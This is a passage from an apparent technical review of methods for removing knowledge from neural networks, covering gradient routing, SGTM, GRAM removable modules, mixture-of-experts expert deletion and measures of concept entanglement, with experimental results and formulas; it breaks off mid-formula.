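For language models, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate. They add new neurons to some layers, train the model from scratch while routing the unwanted text to those neurons, and then delete the added neurons. A few steps of fine-tuning on other text repair some of the disruption caused by the deletion.

The first test used a model with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, about a fifth of the data. Each of the model's first five layers was given 64 extra neurons.

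Even a story about a tree consists mostly of ordinary words, so the strength of the routing depended on how much more often a word appeared in forget stories than in others. For "tree", the factor on the original neurons was −0.75, so training made those neurons worse at predicting the word. Predicting "the" trained all neurons normally. "Bird" was about four times as common in forget stories, which gives a factor of about 0.27. Much of what the model learned from predicting "bird" therefore went into the neurons that the researchers would delete, even though they were not trying to remove birds.

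The researchers varied how many of the forget stories were labeled and treated the rest as ordinary stories. Whenever some labels were missing, routing raised the forget loss more than data filtering did, even after they retrained the models on 64 forget stories. With complete labels, filtering resisted retraining best, and routing did about as well as RMU after they corrected for general damage. Deleting the extra neurons from a model trained without routing had almost no effect, so the increase in forget loss came from routing.

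The loss on other stories also rose, and rose more when the researchers routed more data. The damage is visible in samples from the model. In a story about a kind girl named Lily, the characters "found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy". The missing word is presumably "tree". A model trained on filtered data also wrote about trees incorrectly, turning a big oak tree into someone named Bob who goes to a shop for thread, but its sentences were still grammatical. The routed model's continuation of the same opening was incoherent.

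The virology experiment used the same method on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 chosen tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The deletion caused a lasting rise in loss of 0.18 on the hazardous-biology texts, or 0.17 when the researchers excluded the routed tokens, so it affected more than the words they had chosen.

This is weak evidence that virology can be separated from general biology. The 20 tokens include "DNA", "gene", "cell", "bacteria" and "tumor", which are common throughout biology. Cloud and colleagues compared the hazardous texts only with ordinary educational pages, which would hardly have revealed a loss of general biology. The recovery test was also uneven, because the model trained on 32 large batches of ordinary pages but only two of the hazardous texts. A later version of the paper retrains on the original data mixture instead, which leaves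 the biology loss about 0.1 above its original value and returns the loss on ordinary pages almost to its original value.

### How a region absorbs related text

Routing the gradients for one word can also determine where a model stores related words. Cloud and colleagues showed this with the token "California" in a model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next token was "California", they let the gradient in layers 6 to 18 pass through only the first number in the residual stream, the running total that passes between layers.

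After training, the researchers ranked the whole vocabulary by how strongly this number pushed the model towards predicting each token next. "California" came first, followed closely by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida". The top 300 also included "Sacramento", "Berkeley", "Schwarzenegger", "almonds", "China" and "London", none of which the researchers had routed. When they changed this number while the model was running, the model wrote much more about California and other states.

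The proposed explanation for this effect, called absorption, is that routing a few labelled examples creates features in the region that also help to predict related unlabelled text. This would reduce the errors on that text, so training would push the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same features.

In the three-weight model, for example, the prediction for an unlabelled virology text is already 1 once the second weight has learned its part. There is no error left, so the shared weight doesn't change. If the second weight were switched off for unlabelled texts, the prediction would be 0.64 and training would raise the shared weight to make up the difference. Deleting the second weight would then remove much less virology knowledge.

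A competing design called DEMix seems to fail for this reason. It has separate groups of neurons for forget and retain stories, and only one group is active at a time. An unlabelled story about a tree therefore trains the retain group while the forget group is inactive. Whenever labels were incomplete, switching from the forget group to the retain group made the model better at forget stories, because the retain group had trained on many more stories.

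Absorption makes gaps in the labels less harmful, but it also gives the developer less control over what the region contains. Sacramento is part of the concept of California, but Oregon is only a neighbour, and deleting the California number might also make the model worse at predicting text about Oregon. Cloud and colleagues did not test this. A virology region could similarly absorb molecular biology from unlabelled textbooks, because the same features help to predict both. Deleting the region would then damage the model's knowledge of general biology, even if the developer had never routed a biology textbook to it.

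### Three kinds of training text

Shilov and colleagues developed a less disruptive version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which masks the gradients of parameters instead of activations. Blocking a gradient at an activation changes the signal that reaches earlier layers, and it still lets forget text update the weights that carry the masked neurons' outputs into the residual stream. SGTM computes every gradient normally and then sets the unwanted ones to zero, so the remaining parameters receive their usual updates.

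In the main experiment, the region consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in every layer. Training treats each text according to its label.

| Label | Forward pass | Backward pass | What the text updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | Whole network | Gradients outside the region set to zero | Region only |
| Retain | Region switched off | Ordinary | Everything else |
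| Unlabelled | Whole network | Ordinary | Both |

Switching the region off for retain text prepares the model for the deletion by keeping the rest of the network from depending on the region. Cloud and colleagues did not prepare their virology model this way, and its loss on ordinary pages jumped when they deleted the region.

Switching the region off also keeps neighbouring concepts from being absorbed into it. When the network trains on a biology textbook labelled as retain text, the region is unavailable, so the rest of the network has to learn the textbook's contents. But if a virology paper had the same label, the parameters that stay would learn virology. The retain label is therefore only for text that the developer is sure about, and doubtful text should remain unlabelled.

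### Removing Spanish with incomplete labels

To control the labels exactly, Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove Spanish. They varied the share of Spanish stories that were unlabelled. In the main comparison, when the labels were perfect, a quarter of the English stories had the retain label and the rest were unlabelled.

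Deleting a region can make the Spanish loss misleadingly high if the model merely gives Spanish words a tiny probability. The researchers therefore added a constant to each token's score, choosing the constants to lower the Spanish loss as far as possible without raising the English loss much. They applied the same correction to the filtered models.

Filtering lost its effect quickly when it missed even a few Spanish stories, while SGTM's effect faded more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM's Spanish loss was almost as high as that of a model trained with a perfect filter. But its English loss was also higher, about equal to that of the imperfectly filtered model after 80% of its training.

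Shilov and colleagues also estimated how much unlabelled Spanish reached the parameters that stay. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories and different amounts of Spanish to find the amount that gave the same Spanish loss as SGTM. In one run, the SGTM model had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but matched an ordinary model trained on only 965,000. The ratio, which they call leakage, was 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, since a model trained on filtered data learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

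Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% in this model when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters. But the larger models also trained on more labelled Spanish, so size may not be the only reason they had less leakage.

To look for absorption directly, the researchers took a model trained with perfect labels and measured the gradients that new stories would produce without masking. They divided the size of each gradient by the size of the parameters it would change. Spanish stories mainly affected the region and English stories mainly affected the rest of the network, as expected if absorption occurs. But gradients in the rest of the network were only slightly larger for English than for Spanish, so their size doesn't explain why so little Spanish leaked. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the gradients' direction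 also matters.

### Where to draw the border around biology

English and Spanish are easy to tell apart, but biology has no clear border with medicine or chemistry. In their second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They gave the retain label to a tenth of the articles on other subjects and left the rest unlabelled.

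The weak and strict filters place this border differently. An article on how antibiotics kill bacteria might pass the weak filter as medicine, but the strict filter removes all medicine, chemistry and earth science articles. SGTM labels as biology the same articles that the weak filter removes, and training determines which parameters store any biology in the remaining articles.

The table converts the final losses into compute. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38% less compute than its full training run. A negative penalty means it would need more compute than the full run.

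| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Widening the filter gained very little. It raised the penalty on biology by one percentage point and the penalty on the neighbouring subjects by 60 points. The filtered models did better than the ordinary model on general knowledge because they were trained on fewer subjects with the same compute.

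SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. At any given loss on the neighbouring subjects, its biology loss was higher than either filter's. By the end of training, it did as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute, compared with 5% for the weak filter. Whether the extra removal is worth an additional 31 percentage points of penalty on the neighbouring subjects depends on how dangerous the remaining knowledge is.

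Absorption may explain part of that extra damage. The penalty on general knowledge was only 5%, too small to account for most of it. Training on nine tenths of the medical articles could update the region, so it may have learned medicine as well as biology. But medical articles also contain biology, so a model that had lost its knowledge of biology would be worse at predicting them even if the region held no medicine.

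Shilov and colleagues report only an average for medicine, chemistry and earth science, so we can't tell whether the damage was greatest in medicine, which one would expect, since medicine overlaps most with biology. They repeated the experiment with military articles as the forget set and history, biography and transportation as the neighbours, and found a similar pattern.

### Relearning the deleted biology

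The model trained with SGTM relearned biology as slowly as the strictly filtered one, needing 92 million tokens compared with 13 million after RMU. Its higher biology loss came from many tokens that were moderately harder to predict, which also suggests that it had lost broad knowledge of biology and not just a few technical terms.

A model that is worse at everything might relearn biology slowly for that reason alone. To rule this out, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when they were slightly worse on general knowledge than the SGTM model, and repeated the fine-tuning. The SGTM model now took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss fell faster at first and then followed the weakly filtered model's loss curve, so the deletion had apparently removed some of the biology only superficially.

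### Parameters that both concepts may update

In the basic version of SGTM, forget text updates only the parameters in the region. Shilov and colleagues also tried variants with a third group, joint parameters, which all texts can update and which remain after the region is deleted. Joint parameters might suit knowledge of genetics, since both virology and general biology need it.

In one variant, the joint parameters were the weights that carry the outputs of neurons and attention heads into the running total. Another also made all the attention heads joint. Both had a lower final loss on general knowledge and on the neighbouring subjects than basic SGTM. But at any given loss on those subjects, they removed less biology than SGTM or either filter. Letting biology articles update the joint parameters evidently left some biology in them.

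Joint parameters have another use. With basic SGTM, the model was already poor at biology before the deletion, with a penalty of 85%, so much of the final effect came from learning biology badly. This matters if a developer also wants to offer the complete model to trusted researchers, but not if they only want a model without biology.

A looser, more practical version had 256 neurons per layer in the region. Its joint parameters were the neurons' output weights and the input token embeddings. The penalty on biology was 30% before the deletion and 88% afterwards, somewhat less than after filtering. The penalty on the neighbouring subjects was 3% before the deletion.

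These variants all delete the biology region and keep the joint parameters, so none of them tests whether a shared region can be removed without erasing either concept. Testing that would require deleting the joint parameters and measuring performance on both biology and neighbouring subjects. Masking can also control how much two subjects share, as Wybitul and colleagues did by applying SGTM in only some of the training steps.

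### Cost, scale and labels

The most obvious objection to SGTM is its penalty on general knowledge, which Shilov and colleagues put at 5% in one place and 6% in another. Either would be a large expense in a major training run. The original form of gradient routing was far less efficient. On the Wikipedia test, its final losses roughly matched those the weakly filtered model had reached after only 20% of training. Shilov and colleagues reply that SGTM may be worth the penalty where reliable removal matters and accurate labels are impossible to get.

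Filtering the training data is a strong alternative to routing when the labels are good. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, relative to a baseline of random guessing, and preserved useful abilities. The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues for routing because filters make mistakes and because routing allows developers to give different users different abilities.

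Classifiers can mislabel a lot of text. Shilov and colleagues cite one that caught 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it as a filter would have removed more than 8% of the training data. When they simulated different error rates in the Spanish experiment, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did under most conditions, except when the classifier caught all of it. SGTM's English loss was usually higher, though. Like filtering, routing loses useful text that is wrongly labeled as forget data, because the model learns it in the region that is later deleted.

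The models in these experiments were also tiny by current standards, too small to test meaningfully for dangerous capabilities, so Shilov and colleagues measured only loss. Leakage fell as the models grew, which is encouraging, and Roland and colleagues have since applied routing to models of up to 5 billion parameters with several removable modules. Anthropic, which collaborated on that work, says it has not tested the method at the scale of the most advanced models or in a production training pipeline.

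The need to label data before training is harder to avoid. If a developer discovers a new hazard after training, no dedicated region contains it, so the developer must either retrain the model or use ordinary unlearning. Absorption helps with unlabelled examples, but only for concepts the developer chose before training.

Researchers can sometimes label examples during training instead of beforehand. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. The model has two adapters (small sets of additional parameters), one to keep and one to delete. When the researchers detect unintended behaviour, they block the update to the adapter they will keep and double the update to the one they will delete, which keeps the total amount of learning about the same. They still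 have to recognise some of the bad behaviour when it occurs.

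## Several removable modules around a shared core

A removable region lets a developer offer two versions of a model, one with knowledge of virology and one without. A hospital, a security company and a nuclear laboratory might each need a different version, and training a separate model on filtered data for each would multiply the cost. Roland and colleagues instead train one model with a removable module for each sensitive subject, a design they call GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). With several modules, it matters where the model stores knowledge that two subjects share.

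### One core and a small module for each subject

Transformers alternate between attention and MLP blocks, which are layers of neurons that process each token separately. In every layer, GRAM has one large MLP, the core, and a much smaller one for each subject. It adds up the outputs of those that are switched on:

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

E₁ is the core MLP, and the other Eᵢ are the modules. Each switch mᵢ is 0 or 1, and the core's switch, m₁, is always 1. The attention heads and token embeddings also belong to the core, so the model uses them for every subject.

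The label on a batch of training text determines which parts of the network run and which are updated. A batch of virology papers runs through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but updates the core only with probability p_as. A batch of ordinary text always updates the core. With probability p_cr, it also runs through and updates one randomly chosen module. After training, the developer removes the virology module by setting its switch to 0.

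### Where common knowledge ends up

A model with one number for the core and one for each module shows how these probabilities affect where shared knowledge is stored. Suppose virology and bacteriology each have a module, and both need the same fact about genetics. The core contributes c and the modules contribute m₁ and m₂, so the model predicts c + m₁ on virology texts and c + m₂ on bacteriology texts. The correct prediction is 1 for both, and all three numbers start at zero.

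If p_as is 0, the core learns nothing from either subject, so each module learns its own copy of the fact. Deleting the virology module leaves the bacteriology copy intact. If p_as is higher, texts on both subjects update the core, while each module learns from only one of them. With small steps and equal amounts of text, the core grows 2p_as times as fast as each module, and training ends at

$$c=\frac{2p_{as}}{1+2p_{as}},\qquad m_1=m_2=\frac{1}{1+2p_{as}}.$$

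If only the virology texts contain the fact, the core's share is smaller, at p_as/(1 + p_as).

| p_as | Core's share if both subjects teach the fact | Core's share if only virology teaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

When only virology texts teach the fact, deleting the virology module removes at least half of it from the whole model, including for bacteriology questions that need it. Knowledge that both subjects need can therefore disappear with one module if the labels put all the text that teaches it under one subject.

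Ordinary text can prevent this if it also contains the fact, because it trains the core to predict the fact with every module switched off. Then c reaches 1 and the modules end up contributing nothing. This happens for any p_cr below 1. If p_cr is 1, some module is always on, so the core never has to predict the fact alone and each module keeps part of it.

Under the formula, the prediction is also too high when both modules are on. With p_as at 0.5, the core and the two modules each contribute 0.5, for a total of 1.5 instead of 1. A real network might correct for this double counting in later layers. GRAM's optimizer rescales each update, so the exact shares would differ.

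### Calculating the compute ratio

Roland and colleagues score each model by how much of an ordinary model's training it takes to reach the same loss. To calculate this score, the compute ratio, they measure the ordinary model's loss on each subject about 100 times during training and fit a curve,

$$L(s)=A\,(s+s_0)^{-\alpha},$$

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Inverting the curve gives the number of steps that the ordinary model needed to reach any given loss. The compute ratio of another model is

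$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{tested}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})}.$$

The compute penalty that Shilov and colleagues report is one minus a ratio of this kind. The scale magnifies small differences in loss. If α were 0.1 and s₀ were 0, a loss 5% above the ordinary model's would give a ratio of 0.61. The curve has no lower limit, so a model that beats the ordinary one can have a ratio above 1.

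### Removing topics from children's stories

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on Simple Stories, a set of about two million artificial children's stories on 48 topics. They gave modules to four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, and treated the other 44 as ordinary text. The model had 26 million parameters. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data, one with all four topics removed and four that each kept just one of them. The table gives average compute ratios.

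| Method | Ordinary topics | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

MaxEnt unlearning trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set, but a short fine-tuning run reversed nearly all of its effect. DEMix, which gives each kind of text its own group of neurons, has no large shared core, so each group had to learn basic English from its own share of the stories.

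The ratio of 0.77 on removed topics is about what the filtered models scored. Scores can stay this high because predicting a story about aliens is mostly predicting ordinary children's prose, which a model can learn from the other 44 topics. In one sample, a boy hears a strange whirring noise outside his home. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. Evidently the core had stored the knowledge that all the topics share, so deleting the module did not remove it.

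The two probabilities changed the results in the directions expected from the three-number model. Raising p_as from 0 to 1 increased the score on retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but also increased the score on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. With p_as at 1, the removed topics reached 0.97 after relearning, so the core had learned most of what the modules were supposed to hold.

When p_cr was 0, the core scored 0.98 on ordinary topics by itself but 0.87 with a module on, because the modules had never trained on ordinary stories. Both scores were about 0.93 when p_cr was between 0.4 and 0.8. When p_cr was 1, the core by itself scored only 0.79, because it had come to depend on the modules. Roland and colleagues recommend moderate values for both settings.

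They also increased the number of topics with modules from 4 to 20, keeping the total amount of text for those topics fixed. Scores stayed at about 0.88 on ordinary topics and about 0.9 on retained topics. Scores on removed topics were between 0.65 and 0.74, rising slightly as each module got less text. These are averages, so interference between two similar topics would hardly show.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

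The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core MLP. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the training data. The ordinary text was mostly educational web pages and code in other languages. It also included general scientific papers in the same format as the specialised ones, so that learning the format would not be mistaken for learning the subject.

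GRAM roughly matched filtering on ordinary text, retained subjects and removed subjects. Training the five filtered models took five times as much compute as training GRAM. Roland and colleagues also multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1 instead of switching it fully on or off. As that number increased, the score on the module's subject rose smoothly, reaching about 0.98 for virology, while the score on ordinary text stayed near 1.

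FT-LoRA, an alternative that takes less compute, did about as well as GRAM when only one subject was retained. It trains a core on ordinary text, freezes it, and fits a small adapter (an addition to the existing weights) for each subject. But its scores fell when all four adapters were on. GRAM retained virology equally well with one module on or all four, even though it never trains with all four on.

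Roland and colleagues don't have a clear explanation for the difference. One possibility is double counting, because when two subjects share something that the frozen core lacks, each adapter has to learn its own copy. But GRAM differs in other ways too, such as training its core to work with randomly chosen modules switched on, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

GRAM had a clearer advantage when half the training data was unlabelled. In a 400-million-parameter model, unlabelled text ran through and updated the core and all four modules. With every module deleted, GRAM's average ratio on the four subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and FT-LoRA, both of which treated unlabelled text as ordinary. The ratio on ordinary text was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering. GRAM needed modules about an eighth of their previous relative width to get good results.

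Absorption probably explains why so little of the unlabelled text ended up in the core. But the test deleted all four modules at once, so it would not have shown whether unlabelled virology had ended up in the nuclear physics module. Such misplacement would be a serious risk for two related subjects, such as virology and bacteriology.

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and tested each with only the core and the virology module turned on. Larger models did relatively worse on the three removed subjects, and fine-tuning on a fixed amount of text restored less of their performance. The trend was the same with filtering. The researchers suggest that small models mainly learn general language, which transfers from ordinary text, while larger models learn more that is specific to a subject.

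The results for the two largest sizes come from single training runs. The 5-billion-parameter model also retained virology better than the trend predicted, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in how they combined batches. The change let different kinds of text contribute to the same update, while each module still received gradients only from its own batches. In a separate single run with 200 million parameters, it raised the retained ratio from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the removed ratio almost unchanged (0.70 and 0.69). This effect was larger than that of either probability on the stories.

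### Why distant subjects are a weak test

None of these experiments gave modules to two closely related subjects. The story experiment comes closest to measuring one module's effect on another subject. With the alien module on, alien stories scored 0.99 and deadline stories scored 0.61, so the alien module did not bring back the other topic. But those topics have little in common, and neither do virology and Lisp. Modules for virology and bacteriology could fail in ways this comparison would not reveal, such as double counting what they share.

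The experiments also give little information about virology and general biology. General biology was scored only as part of the ordinary text, where educational web pages of all kinds made up 83% of the tokens, so even severe damage to molecular biology might barely change the average.

Roland and colleagues also measured which words became harder to predict without the virology module. In a sentence about how the herpes simplex virus lies dormant, these included "latency", "viral" and "expression". "Expression" is a general term in genetics, and it may have become harder to predict only because the sentence was about virology. Testing the word in a sentence about plants or fruit flies would show whether the deletion had also harmed the model's knowledge of genetics.

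Success on distant subjects still shows that a core can work without its modules, and that knowledge common in ordinary text can stay in the core. This is encouraging for separating virology from general biology, as long as the ordinary text includes plenty of genetics. It is much less informative about two specialised subjects that share knowledge found almost nowhere else.

According to Roland and colleagues, a newer design by Ghosal and colleagues (2026) uses sparse masks to assign individual facts to removable parameters, but does not block those facts' gradients from reaching the shared parameters. This could leave more of a fact in the shared parameters after the removable ones are deleted.

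### Removing experts by domain

Many current language models contain removable parts, although nobody assigned these parts to subjects. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. If the router sent all virology text to certain experts, one could delete those experts.

An early design assigned experts to domains in advance. *DEMix Layers* (2021) reports perplexity, the exponential of the loss, for eight domains. Removing the medical expert raised perplexity on medical text from 12.4 to 18.6, compared with 21.9 for a model trained without medical text. Removal therefore had much of the effect of excluding medical text from training, but some medical knowledge probably remained in the shared parameters or in other experts.

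Experts that specialise without labels are harder to match to subjects. *OLMoE* (2024) measures specialisation as the share of a domain's tokens that the router sends to an expert. By this measure, experts in the OLMoE model specialised in different kinds of data, while those in Mixtral, another open model, hardly did. But *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter criterion and found no OLMoE experts that specialised in school and university subjects, so an expert can apparently favour one source of text without being specific to a subject.

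The amount of sharing also depends on how many experts one counts. *PreMoE* (2025) ranked the experts in DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, by their usefulness for different domains. The domains shared 80–86% of their top 128 experts, but only 4–16% of their top two. The 128 were half of all the experts, so randomly chosen sets of that size would overlap by 50% on average. The paper interprets the lower-ranked experts as a shared backbone that a model needs for broad ability.

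A small shared region can be essential to every concept that uses it. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a few experts whose removal made DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model produce repetitive text and lose the ability to reason. These experts were largely the same for English, Chinese, mathematics and code. Removing three other experts raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71.

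### How much removing one subject harms another

Park and colleagues designed their model, Monet, to have experts that specialise more narrowly. Each layer has 262,144 of them, which it builds by combining 512 first halves with 512 second halves. In one version, the expert that combines halves i and j computes

$$E_{ij}(x)=V_j\,\sigma(U_i x+b_i^1)+b_j^2,$$

where σ is a nonlinear function. Deleting this expert stops the model from using that combination, but other experts still use both halves. The deletion therefore changes which calculations the model performs without necessarily removing the underlying parameters.

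They assigned an expert to a domain if the router was at least twice as likely to use it for that domain as for any other. The method therefore removed a domain's own experts and kept those that two domains used about equally.

They then tested 14 domains using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Deleting a domain's experts lowered accuracy in that domain by 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points. These drops are small partly because models of this size answer only about 35% of the questions correctly, and guessing gives 25%. The next table shows how deleting the biology experts affected accuracy in chemistry, and vice versa.

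| Model | Loss in one direction (points) | Loss in the other direction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Monet | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| OLMoE, most active expert removed | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Dense Llama-style model, neurons suppressed | 3.2 | 3.5 |

For biology and health, deleting one subject's experts from Monet lowered the other subject's score by 1.9 points, and the reverse deletion produced a gain of 0.6. Some unrelated scores rose by as much as 1.7 points after a deletion, so part of these differences is probably noise. Still, the 2.4-point loss between biology and chemistry was the largest that any Monet deletion caused outside its target. Deleting one subject may therefore damage a closely related one, even when the method spares experts that both use equally.

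Programming languages provide a clearer test, because they have different syntax but require many of the same skills. Park and colleagues took a version of Monet trained on code, deleted the experts for one language at a time, and measured how many problems the model could solve with 100 attempts at each.

| Language deleted | Change on that language (points) | Average change on the five others (points) |
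|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |

Some individual effects were larger than the averages. Deleting Java's experts lowered the Python score by 5.3 points, but deleting Python's experts raised the Java score by 0.6. A symmetric measure of overlap, such as the cosine between two directions, can't predict this difference, so a developer would have to test both deletions.

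These results show that a model can lose much of its ability in one language while keeping most of its ability in closely related ones. They don't show that the shared experts were dispensable, because Park and colleagues left those in place. Whole experts may also be too coarse a unit. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* reports that neurons that matter to several domains often lie inside the same few experts. Its method for shrinking a model keeps one set of neurons for all the domains and preserves ability better than a method that selects neurons by their gradients.

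### Overlapping experts that still add something

*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026) tested whether an expert in open mixture-of-experts models is redundant if another expert responds to nearly the same features. It described each expert's inputs by 128 directions, then divided the distance between different experts' directions by the variation in directions within a single expert's inputs. A ratio well above 1 would mean that the experts handled clearly separate regions. Across six models, the ratio ranged from 0.78 to 1.06, so the experts overlapped about as much as different parts of one expert's inputs.

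They also measured how much of a token's activation each additional expert could account for. Let ρ(P) be the fraction that the experts in a set P leave unexplained. The contribution of another expert, c, is

$$q(c\mid P)=\frac{\rho(P)-\rho(P\cup\{c\})}{\rho(P)}.$$

If the experts already chosen leave 40% of the activation unexplained and adding another reduces this to 32%, the added expert's q is 0.2, because it explains a fifth of what remained. In all 39 comparisons across three models, the expert the router chose next explained more of the remainder than the best expert it had not chosen. But this advantage was smaller when the expert was added to those actually chosen than when it was added to alternative sets. The router seems to choose experts that suit the token, even when they explain much of the same activation.

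Later experts could still be useful despite their low geometric novelty. Adding the next expert lowered the loss in 24 of the 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. In one layer of OLMoE, the first addition lowered the loss by 0.091 and the last by 0.003. Small individual contributions can still add up to a large effect. Replacing all seven later experts in that layer raised the loss by 0.085 more than replacing the highest-ranked one did.

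Two experts can read the same direction and compute different things from it. For example, if one outputs max(0, x) and the other outputs max(0, x − 1), their outputs are 0.5 and 0 when x is 0.5, and 2 and 1 when x is 2. Comparing only their input directions would not distinguish them. Tian and colleagues likewise measured the experts' inputs, not what the experts compute from them.

Tian and colleagues therefore recommend using similarity only to find candidates for removal, then measuring the model's output without those experts. They also advise testing each candidate alongside the experts that will remain, because removing one expert changes how much the others contribute.

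## Experiments that test whether two concepts can be separated

If shared structure makes it hard to delete one concept and keep its neighbour, deletion should get easier as the two share less. Most studies have tested this on a single trained network by comparing pairs of concepts that overlap a lot with pairs that overlap a little. Wybitul and colleagues instead trained several networks on the same data, so that the same subjects overlapped to different degrees. Both approaches measure the harm from deleting one concept, but testing whether a shared region is dispensable requires removing that region alone.

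### Comparing forget sets in one network

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, made image classifiers forget different sets of 3,000 training images. They measured how entangled each forget set F was with the retain set R by comparing the spread within the two sets to the distance between them:

$$ES=\frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j\in F}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_F\rVert^2}{\frac12\big(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_F-\mu\rVert^2\big)}$$

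Here φ is an image's activation vector just before the output layer, μ_R and μ_F are the averages for the retained and forget sets, and μ is the average over all the images. In one dimension, with two retained images at −4 and −2 and two forget images at 2 and 4, the entanglement score is 2/9, or about 0.22. If the sets move until their averages are −0.3 and 0.3, without changing their spread, the score rises to about 22.

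The score depends only on averages and spread, so it can be misleading. If every retained image has an activation of 0, while half the forget images have an activation of −1 and half have an activation of 1, the two averages are equal and the score is infinite. Yet checking whether the activation is zero would separate the two sets perfectly.

To get forget sets with different scores, Zhao and colleagues ranked the training images by distance from μ and took images from different parts of the ranking. For CIFAR-10, the low, medium and high sets scored 310, 1,077 and 1,612. For CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, they scored 964, 2,831 and 3,877. The low set for CIFAR-100 scored about the same as the medium set for CIFAR-10, so comparing scores makes sense only within a network.

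They judged each method by how closely its accuracy matched that of a model retrained without the forget set. If d is the absolute difference in accuracy, the measure is

$$\mathrm{ToW}=(1-d_{\text{forget}})(1-d_{\text{retain}})(1-d_{\text{test}}).$$

Differences of 10, 5 and 5 percentage points would give a score of 0.81. Every method scored lower on the highly entangled set than on the least entangled one, and methods that train the model on wrong labels did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when a forget image and a retained image have similar activations, forcing the wrong class on one also forces it on the other.

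The weakness of this design is that the three forget sets contain different images, which may differ in more than entanglement. Zhao and colleagues found that most methods had more trouble with images the model had memorised, meaning those it classified correctly only if they were in its training data. If the entangled images were also more memorised, entanglement might explain only part of the difference in results.

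*AI Engram* (2026) has the same limitation but suggests that the damage to similar concepts can be small. Its method extracts the part of a CIFAR-100 classifier's weights associated with one class and removes it. Other classes in the same broad group, such as oak trees when the target was maple trees, lost 0.80 percentage points of accuracy on average, and classes in different groups lost almost nothing. Within a group, the loss increased smoothly with the similarity between the classes' average activations.

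Entanglement among the facts in a forget set may make them easier to remove. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scores how strongly a fact is connected to other facts in a language model. Before unlearning, models recalled highly connected facts more easily (average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). After a form of gradient ascent, the most connected facts were the least likely to survive. The paper proposes that many of the facts to be forgotten rely on the same parameters, so gradient ascent changes those parameters repeatedly. With another unlearning method, the correlation between connection and recall was still positive but weaker (0.16 to 0.33). An entanglement score therefore can't predict the effect of unlearning unless we also know which facts are entangled and which unlearning method is used.

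Other measures compare directions instead of sets of activations. *GRACE* (2026), a method for erasing several concepts from an image generator, finds a set of orthogonal directions for each concept at a given layer and calculates

$$O_{mn}=\frac{\lVert V_m^{\top}V_n\rVert_F^2}{\min(K_m,K_n)},$$

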